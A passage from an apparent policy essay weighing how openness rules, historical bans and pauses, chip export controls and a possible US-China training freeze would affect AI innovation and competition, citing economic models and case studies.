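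Amodei does want three other measures: stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models. The first two could hurt American start-ups even without a ban. He thinks distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and a White House official has accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to create Kimi K3. If they are right, stopping distillation would weaken or delay the free models that start-ups rely on. Stopping it may still be worthwhile to preserve the leaders' incentive to innovate, but Amodei's statement does not account for this harm to competition.

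### When a developer chooses to be open

Developers themselves also restrict openness for commercial reasons. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this is profitable. In the paper's model, an incumbent sells access to its AI model to a customer that builds an application on it. In a second period, an entrant offers an equally capable AI model for a low fee, and the customer chooses between them.

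Openness here includes weights, documentation and tools. It makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the customer can later reuse much of this public material to adapt the entrant's model. The customer's experience with the incumbent's model still protects the incumbent, because that experience doesn't transfer to another model.

Building an application of quality *Q* on the incumbent's model costs *cQ*² / (1 + *η*₁) in the first period, where *η*₁ is the incumbent's openness and *c* sets the scale of the cost. In the second period, both developers are fully open and charge the same low fee. Staying with the incumbent then divides the customer's cost by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period use and *k* is how much the customer learns from each unit of use. Switching to the entrant divides it by 1 + *η*₁ instead. The customer therefore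 stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the incumbent can charge 2.5 or 0.5, *c* is 1 and full openness is 1.5. Their equations give the results below, where welfare is all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

| Learning (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness | Use in each period | Second-period supplier | Effect on welfare of compulsory full openness |
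|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1, then 14.1 | Entrant | None |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7, then 7.5 | Incumbent | Up 173% |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4, then 13.6 | Incumbent | Down 3% |

When customers learn little, keeping them is expensive, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets them leave. When they learn more, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. When they learn a lot, it charges a low fee and can be nearly fully open, because customers use the model so much that switching is no longer worthwhile.

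Openness alone therefore helps the entrant, but a low fee combined with partial openness can shut it out by tying customers to the incumbent through experience. In an extension where the entrant has to pay to enter, it may stay out altogether. Requiring full openness can then raise welfare by bringing the entrant in, if the cost of entry is moderate.

In the last row, compulsory openness reduces welfare because the incumbent can no longer keep the customer. It therefore stops investing in the relationship and raises its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period, and the gain in the second is too small to make up for it. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". In this illustration it occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the model. The gains from compulsory openness are much larger than this loss and occur over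 a wider range of *k*.

The trap also depends on the incumbent still controlling the price of running its model. If the weights are public and the licence allows anyone to host them, other hosts can undercut the high fee. A more serious objection to compulsory openness is that a company that had to publish everything might never spend billions on training. The economic model doesn't capture this because it takes the quality of AI models as given.

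Under a milder proposal from the Manhattan Institute, developers that want antitrust protection for cooperating on security would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The schedule would let new entrants plan products around upcoming releases, which they cannot do now because American open releases are voluntary and irregular.

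### Narrower rules

The proposals under discussion would affect entrants very differently. A start-up that builds on an open model has different interests from a small American developer that publishes one.

| Rule | Start-up building on an open model | Small American developer publishing one |
|---|---|---|
| American companies may not use Chinese models | Has to rebuild its product or pay more | Gains customers |
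| No Chinese models in federal systems or contract work | Affected if it sells to the government or its contractors | Gains some customers |
| Developers must monitor all users or be able to withdraw a model | Keeps the models it has but gets few new ones | Has to stop publishing |
| Testing before release above a capability level | Loses access only to models that fail | Exempt until its model reaches the level |

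The House chairs recommended the second of these rules, along with removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The rule is easier to defend in court than a general ban, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. It also does not restrict most start-ups, but one that hopes to win a federal contract someday may avoid Chinese models from the beginning, and would then pay more than its competitors for years.

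Of the four approaches, testing models above a capability level is best for entrants if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* likewise recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. Amodei supports industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

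A test that treats open and closed models alike would still be harder for open ones to pass. A closed model can pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests. Testers of an open model have to assume someone will remove those blocks, so they judge what the model can do without them. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

The exemption for followers may also not last long. If open models are two to six months behind, the best of them will reach the leaders' current capability level within about half a year. Their developers would then bear the same costs of waiting as under any approval rule. If a model fails the test, the government could let its developer sell monitored access to it while keeping the weights private, so that the company would not lose its whole investment.

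Start-ups that adapt a tested model would need a separate rule. Retesting every modified version would impose costs on thousands of small companies that make harmless changes. A better rule would require a new test only when someone adds a large amount of training or deliberately trains the model in a dangerous field such as virology. S.B. 1047's $10 million threshold would cover large amounts of added training but miss training in dangerous fields when it is cheap.

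## What earlier bans, pauses and approval rules did to innovation

No government has paused frontier AI, so evidence about how a pause would affect innovation has to come from other restrictions. LeCun's favourite example is the printing press, and Ng has discussed the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s. American drug approval, the European halt on genetically modified crops and Italy's block on ChatGPT are less well known in this debate, but there is more data on them.

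### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

In the April 2023 conversation, LeCun said that the Ottomans had stopped the printing press because they feared for religious orthodoxy and their own power, and that the region then became an intellectual backwater. In a November 2026 post quoted by NDTV, he said only that they had banned printing in Arabic "so they would keep in control of the dogma", a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

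The story of a general Ottoman ban on printing goes back to André Thevet, a French friar, who wrote in 1584 that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces how later historians repeated this claim. According to Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, she could find only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected two Italian merchants who imported printed books. The other, from 1727, allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, adds that Bayezid accepted a printed Italian geography book as a gift in the year of his supposed ban, and that Jewish refugees set up a press in Istanbul ten years later.

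Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that nobody has proved the early decrees existed, but they still think the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. Jews and Armenians could print in their own alphabets, but all the Arabic-script books found in the empire that were printed before the eighteenth century came from abroad. Müteferrika also had to ask for permission to print, and the decree that granted it included a promise that the technique would not be hidden again.

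In their explanation, a sultan relied on religious scholars to persuade people to pay taxes, and printing would have weakened the scholars. If printing raised the empire's output from 100 to 120 but cut the share the sultan could collect from 10% to 8%, his revenue would fall from 10 to 9.6. He would therefore restrict printing even though it would make his subjects richer. LeCun describes a similar motive.

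Others think there was little to restrict. Leber argues that Ottoman Muslims wanted few printed books and could import them. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had been a prisoner of the Ottomans, denied that there was a ban and wrote that the Ottomans wanted to protect the livelihoods of tens of thousands of copyists (quoted in Pearse, *Printing banned by Islam?*, 2009). Printing did not boom once it was permitted. Müteferrika had printed only about 16 works when he died in the 1740s, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth century. But the decree of 1727 excluded books on religion and religious law, which may have been the ones people most wanted to buy, since religious books were the main business of the Jewish and Armenian presses.

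Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports that only 142 books came out in the Ottoman Empire between 1726 and 1838, whereas printers in the West had already published 30,000 different books by 1500. It also reports that European counties that spent longer under Ottoman rule had fewer print shops and universities in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and are poorer today. Around 1864, literacy in the formerly Ottoman part of Romania was about 20 percentage points lower than in the formerly Habsburg part, and the gap didn't close until 2002. These comparisons reflect everything that came with Ottoman rule, including its taxes and schools, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the lack of printing.

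The effect on the market is clearer. Copyists kept their trade, and foreign printers supplied what demand there was. If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the case is a serious warning against letting a government decide for generations who may spread knowledge. It is therefore more relevant to a lasting ban on open-weight models, the subject of LeCun's 2026 post, than to a six-month halt in training.

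### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The rest of molecular biology could carry on. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

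The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the risk. Some experiments needed only an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The scientists still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but generally did. After years without an accident, the NIH relaxed them, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

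The biotechnology industry started almost immediately. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The following year its scientists got bacteria to make a human hormone, and in 1978 they produced human insulin, which American regulators approved for sale in 1982.

The guidelines influenced who won the race to make genetically engineered insulin. A Harvard team under Walter Gilbert wanted to use human DNA, which required the strictest containment, so it had to take its work to a military laboratory in England. Genentech, a start-up, and its partners built the gene chemically, and synthetic DNA faced looser restrictions. Genentech won partly because its method avoided the supposed hazard. It then licensed its insulin to Eli Lilly, which was already the leading American seller and kept that position.

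There is no good estimate of how much harm the pause did. It applied worldwide, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison, and in 1974 there was no industry whose output could be measured. The growth that followed makes serious lasting damage very unlikely, but genetically engineered insulin could have arrived some months earlier without the pause. Nobody knows whether the containment rules prevented an accident. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than critics had feared, so the pause may have done little to improve safety as well as little harm.

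Ng approved of the Asilomar rules because of the danger of escape, but the rules were also economically unusual. The biologists gave up a few months of publications. They had no customers or shareholders, and many depended on public funders who could enforce whatever the field agreed. AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue and must pay for their data centres whether or not they are training anything. A pause of the same length would cost them far more and put them under much greater pressure to break it.

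### American drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to show that it was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and let the FDA stop or change trials on patients. Economists have measured the effect of these amendments on innovation more fully than that of any other approval rule.

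*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new chemical entities introduced fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. These are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before, and they include almost all important advances. Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94 between the same periods.

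Peltzman estimated how many drugs a year companies would have introduced without the amendments. He assumed that companies wanted more drugs on the market when prescriptions and spending on doctors were growing, and that each year they closed part of the gap between the number they had and the number they wanted. He fitted this model to the years from 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

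This conclusion depends heavily on the projection. New drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model treats that as the bottom of a cycle and predicts a recovery, but he had only 15 years of data. If introductions had stayed at 27, the law would explain a loss of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. Introductions may also have fallen because companies had used up the easiest discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, and the thalidomide disaster probably made companies and doctors more cautious.

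Britain, which had a much lighter system in the 1960s, provides a check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later period. He thought the British comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs not worth taking through the FDA. Later work on research productivity suggests a similar relative fall, of about half, since new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had causes that both countries shared, but the law may well have halved the number of new drugs.

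The burden fell mainly on small companies. By the later 1970s the United States had far fewer independent sources of new drugs than just after the Second World War, and smaller firms in particular had stopped looking for them. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the FDA's rules had badly damaged small firms' research productivity, while the largest firms gained because they faced less competition. Peltzman's data also show signs of a large fixed cost. The average market that an important new drug entered made up 1.8% of all prescriptions before 1962 and 3.5% afterwards. Companies had turned to diseases with more patients, much as app developers needed bigger audiences after the GDPR.

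Approval rules also restrict companies that copy old drugs. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, significantly more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after the United States made generic drugs easier to approve in 2017. Easier entry for copies discouraged innovation, which slightly complicates the usual complaint that regulation harms innovation, but consumers gained more from the lower prices than they lost.

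Peltzman also asked whether the missing drugs were worth having. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims before 1962, demand for a typical new drug would have dropped as doctors learned what it really did. He compared how demand changed before and after the law, and concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equal to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

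That estimate leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. It therefore cannot settle the argument about AI, where the main reason for an approval rule is to prevent disasters. Useless drugs were also a real problem. When the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products it had approved on safety grounds alone between 1938 and 1962, they found that roughly a thousand did not work as claimed.

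The FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market under the law in force before 1962, even though the drug is the standard argument for the 1962 law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) points out that the drug was still under review when reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe, and that the agency would probably have approved it eventually. It cites two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped it. If so, a reviewer protected Americans by repeatedly asking for more data, which delayed approval. The delay helped because Europeans were already taking the drug and its effects were becoming visible. Delaying a technology everywhere at once would not produce that kind of information.

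### The European halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004. National governments stopped giving the approvals that existing law provided for, though no law required them to stop. In June 1999, five of them, including France and Italy, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, where a panel found in 2006 that it had caused undue delay.

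Companies could still do research and apply to test plants in the field, but applications for field trials fell by roughly three-quarters in the few years after 1998. The European Commission's research centre surveyed laboratories and companies in the early 2000s, and most of the companies that answered had recently cancelled GM projects, often because of what they described as unclear rules and an uncertain market.

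Companies fund research because they expect sales. At a 10% cost of capital, postponing a product's profits by six years reduces their value today by 44%, which is enough to make many projects unprofitable. European seed companies were in a worse position because they did not know the wait would be six years.

The halt probably resulted from public hostility as much as it caused the decline. Europeans had just been through the mad cow disease scandal, and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products. Some companies would have cut their research even if governments had continued to approve new crops. Lifting the halt changed little. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules, but many governments still voted against new crops. BASF first sought approval for its Amflora potato in 1996 and received it in 2010. In 2012 the company moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology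 business to North Carolina because Europeans did not accept the technology. A maize approved in 1998 has been almost the only GM crop grown commercially in the EU since.

The world's seed industry became much more concentrated in these years, but this began before the halt. Monsanto bought a series of large seed companies between 1996 and 1998, and DuPont began buying Pioneer, the biggest American maize breeder, in 1997. They wanted to combine patented genes with good seed varieties, mostly for American farmers. The halt may have added to the concentration, because a small European company with a new GM crop had no home market, while Monsanto could earn money in America and wait. Within Europe, the few crops approved before 1998 faced no new GM competitors, but they had so few buyers that this was not worth much. Conventional plant breeders probably benefited most in Europe. These effects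 are hard to separate from those of the mergers and patents that were changing the industry anyway.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, citing the GDPR, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to having their data used for training. The block came without warning and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

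Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the four working days before Italy's block on ChatGPT with the first four after it. The Italians' overall output did not change significantly. The only clear overall loss was in closing issues (resolving reported bugs and requests). On an average day, 1.4% of all the programmers closed at least one issue, and the block reduced the share among Italians by almost half a percentage point.

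Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT. On an average day 23% of them produced something, and the block raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these programmers proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong, though ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

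An earlier version of this research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a very different result. It used hourly data on about 8,000 professional programmers and found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version, so anyone who cites the 50% fall as the effect of banning AI is relying on a superseded result.

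Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. During the block, Italian companies in information and in professional and technical services, where ChatGPT can do many of the tasks, lost about 9% relative to less exposed companies and their foreign matches. Smaller and younger companies lost about 7% relative to larger and older ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly.

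Bertomeu and colleagues infer that ChatGPT had been helping small companies to catch up with established ones, and that the block protected incumbents. This supports Ng's concern for entrants, but 9% is implausibly large for a month without a chatbot. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would have lost only about 0.6% of its value if the block had wiped out a month's profit. Investors may have feared years of strict European regulation, which would explain why the prices did not recover in the two months after the service came back. Other news about these industries could also have affected the prices. Even the small companies in the sample were listed on a stock exchange, so the results do not cover the start-ups that Ng has in mind. The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Those in Italy issued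 fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate.

Even a precise measurement of the Italian block's effects would be little help in estimating those of a training pause, because the block took away a tool that people were already using. A training pause would leave existing models available and delay the next one. People would lose the difference between the model they have and the better one they would have had, which would be close to zero on the first day and grow for as long as the pause lasted.

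The Italian studies also measure how Italians did relative to people who still had ChatGPT. A company can lose value because its foreign rivals have a tool that it lacks, and that disadvantage would vanish if nobody had the tool. Italians could also find substitutes easily. GitHub's coding assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, kept working in Italy, as did some rival chatbots. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped. OpenAI kept training new models during the block, so the block provides no evidence about how a halt affects the frontier.

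### Length, exits and the thing restricted

| Case | What the restriction covered | Length | Way out | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman printing | Printing in Arabic script, to a disputed extent | Over 200 years | None | Very few books, for disputed reasons |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments | 7 months, then containment rules | A conference planned from the start | No visible lasting loss |
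| American drugs | Sale, and trials on patients | Permanent | Approval of each drug | New drugs perhaps halved |
| GM crops in the EU | Approval for sale and growing | 5½ years | Labelling rules, which did not satisfy opponents | Much less research |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Use of one product | 4 weeks | Changes to privacy and age checks | No clear overall effect on programmers |

The short restrictions seem to have done the least damage, partly because the problems behind them were solved quickly. The biologists lifted their pause once they had agreed on how to contain the risk, and a few changes to a website satisfied Italy's regulator. Had either problem been harder to solve, the restriction would have lasted longer and done more damage. An AI pause with an initial six-month limit could turn out like Asilomar or like the GM halt, depending on what researchers learn in those six months.

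A condition for ending a restriction helps only if someone can tell when it has been met and must then act. OpenAI knew what it had to change, and one authority could close the matter. The European governments also stated a condition, but after the EU met it, many kept voting no because their voters still disliked GM food. Susan Rice's proposed freeze has the same weakness unless the American and Chinese governments agree beforehand on what would count as proof that people will stay in control.

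The cases also don't fit well with LeCun's rule that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. The restriction on recombinant DNA research did no visible lasting harm to innovation. The restrictions on selling drugs and GM crops substantially reduced research, because companies stopped looking for products they might never be allowed to sell. A government that wants to protect innovation therefore has to consider how any restriction changes what a developer can expect to earn. By that measure, a brief halt in training with a credible end could discourage AI research less than a permanent approval rule for finished models, even though only the halt restricts research directly.

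## Slowing in one country while others continue

A government can restrict only the companies within its reach. If the United States slows its developers and China does not, Chinese developers can catch up, and American researchers and investors have a reason to go where the rules are lighter. In the earlier example, a leader six months ahead lost its whole lead in a year when it moved at half speed and its follower did not slow down.

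Whether a rule pushes AI developers abroad depends on what it restricts. If a country limits training within its borders, a developer can avoid the limit by training elsewhere. Moving doesn't help with a limit on sales, such as the EU's AI Act, because it applies to every company that sells in that market. A developer that dislikes such a law can only delay launching its product there or stay out of the market.

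A foreign rival that catches up usually increases competition. A Brazilian company that could buy a good model from only two American developers is better off when a Chinese developer sells one too. The catch-up harms the American developers and perhaps American security. This version of the objection is therefore mainly about national power, and someone who cares only about customers has little reason to accept it.

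### Trump's argument and the size of the lead

President Trump answered Amodei's September essay within a day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026), but he thought "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never materialise. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the companies' fears "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. His former adviser David Sacks objected that the same regulation would protect those leaders from newer rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that it could bankrupt them.

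The lead that Trump wants to keep is measured in months. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by mid-2026, independent assessments put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The measurements of open-weight models described earlier show a similar gap, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

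A lead this short would probably not survive a long halt that bound only American companies, but it could easily survive the laws that American states have passed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that safety campaigners' next demands (outside audits and a way to verify where chips are) would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden. If a 1% burden slowed a developer by 1%, the developer would lose less than four days a year. The same essay points out that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. PauseAI, the strictest of the campaign groups, asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Trump's argument is a good argument against a unilateral American halt, but hardly anyone is proposing one.

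### How quickly a follower catches a leader that stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long a leader would stay ahead if it did stop alone. In his model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If the gap at the moment of the halt is *G*, the follower's own research adds *a* a month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches up after

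*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

months. Suppose the follower is 30 units behind and gains five units a month, four of them through diffusion. At a constant speed it would catch up in six months. But δ is 4/30, so the formula gives about twelve.

In Gan's baseline, too, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the twelve months is an assumption rather than a measurement of how fast China would catch up. From these numbers, he calculated that 81% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion at the start.

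They may well be too generous. They imply that the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its own computing power, which seems very little for the Chinese developers. The follower catches up in 7.6 months if diffusion accounts for 41% of its progress, but in only 4.4 months if it learns nothing from the leader and has equal computing power.

A leader that slows down is in a better position than one that stops. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the baseline, that is about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The United States could therefore slow down and lose much of its lead without falling behind China, though a small lead would leave it little time to react if something changed.

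Some domestic rules could even make the world less safe. Gan considers a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most powerful. A follower that keeps racing then catches up. In the model, the chance that one country or the other causes a catastrophe rises from 80% without the rule to 97% with it. These figures are not forecasts, since they come from a scenario in which an unrestricted leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The fact that the risk rises matters more than the exact figures, because it means that people who worry about safety, too, have a reason to ask what the follower will do.

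### What chip controls do to the gap

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in early 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had become even more important.

Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad. A company's newest model is on average three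 months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year, so the change would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag even if the quality of its new models did not suffer.

The controls' effect so far is hard to judge. Four years after they began, the gap is still only a few months, but nobody can observe how small it would be without them. *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the controls have also encouraged China to develop its own chips.

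Gan's model includes rough equivalents of such policies. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter hardware controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, by keeping methods secret and stopping the copying of models, lengthens it to 14.9. Secrecy has the larger effect mainly because Gan assumes that the follower depends heavily on the leader. If Chinese developers do more of their own research than Gan assumes, chips matter more.

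### A freeze on both sides

Susan Rice's proposed freeze on training and releasing new models would bind both countries, so the follower could not race to catch up while the leader paused. In an interview in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, she said that during the freeze, experts from both countries and elsewhere would look for technical ways to prevent terrorists or hostile states from using AI to make weapons, and to prevent humans from losing control of AI agents. Competition could resume once they had solutions, which every later model would have to include. If they found none, the freeze would continue.

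Rice compared this to ice hockey during the Winter Olympics, when the professional league pauses and no team gains an advantage. She thinks Beijing has its own reasons to agree, because a government that depends on control does not want to lose control of AI, and it has no interest in arming terrorists.

Amodei is more cautious. Under his plan, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible, while recognising that compliance is hard to verify, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He warned against naivety and considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and placed it at the very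 edge of what is possible. As quoted in The Times of Israel, he argues for trying because each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress.

The Chinese government called his essay's appeal for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

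Beijing had responded similarly in private. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first official talks, held in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic matter and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Yet in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments, they quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down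 AI* (2026).

China also regulates its own developers, and already reviews models before release to control their output. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that it is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and giving access only to approved users, much as Washington did with Mythos that summer. These measures restrict release and not training, so they would not stop China from catching up, but they weaken the claim that China will develop AI as fast as it can whatever the danger.

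The terms of a freeze may be a bigger obstacle than the idea. When Rice says that nobody would fall behind, she means that China would stay a few months behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. A ceiling at the American level would let Chinese companies catch up before they stopped, so it should be easier for China to accept and much harder for the United States. Chip controls create a similar conflict because they give the United States something to bargain with but also confirm the Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is a means of holding China back.

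### How long both sides could keep to an agreement

Even under a fair agreement, countries may be tempted to cheat. Gan imagines a verified pause of 36 months, in which each side declares its computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The capability gap stays fixed, but both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level, which leaves the leader less time to discover the programme and respond.

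In Gan's illustrative numbers, continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and cheating that the other side does not answer in time 3.2. If the inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating does not pay if the chance *p* of timely discovery satisfies

2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. The inspectors thus don't need to be very good to deter a government that calculates in this way, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

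As the available time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of at most 0.056 times a month.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Would both countries pay? |
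|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it can't begin. If restarting development after an alarm takes two months, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

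Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, so a negotiator should not plan around month 18.9. He also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and he counts a country as having lost its position once the other passes the frozen frontier, even temporarily. In his baseline, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cares only about who gets there first would therefore have less to fear from cheating.

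The shrinking window depends much less on these choices. The window shrinks when a pause lets computing power grow, which suggests that a treaty should limit new chips as well as training. A shrinking window is also a serious problem for a freeze with no end date, such as Rice's, unless inspections become cheaper or better.

In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up so fast that no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost. A follower with fewer chips is easier to monitor. The deal that China is most likely to accept, one that lets it become America's equal, may therefore be the hardest to verify.

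### When self-interest favours a moratorium

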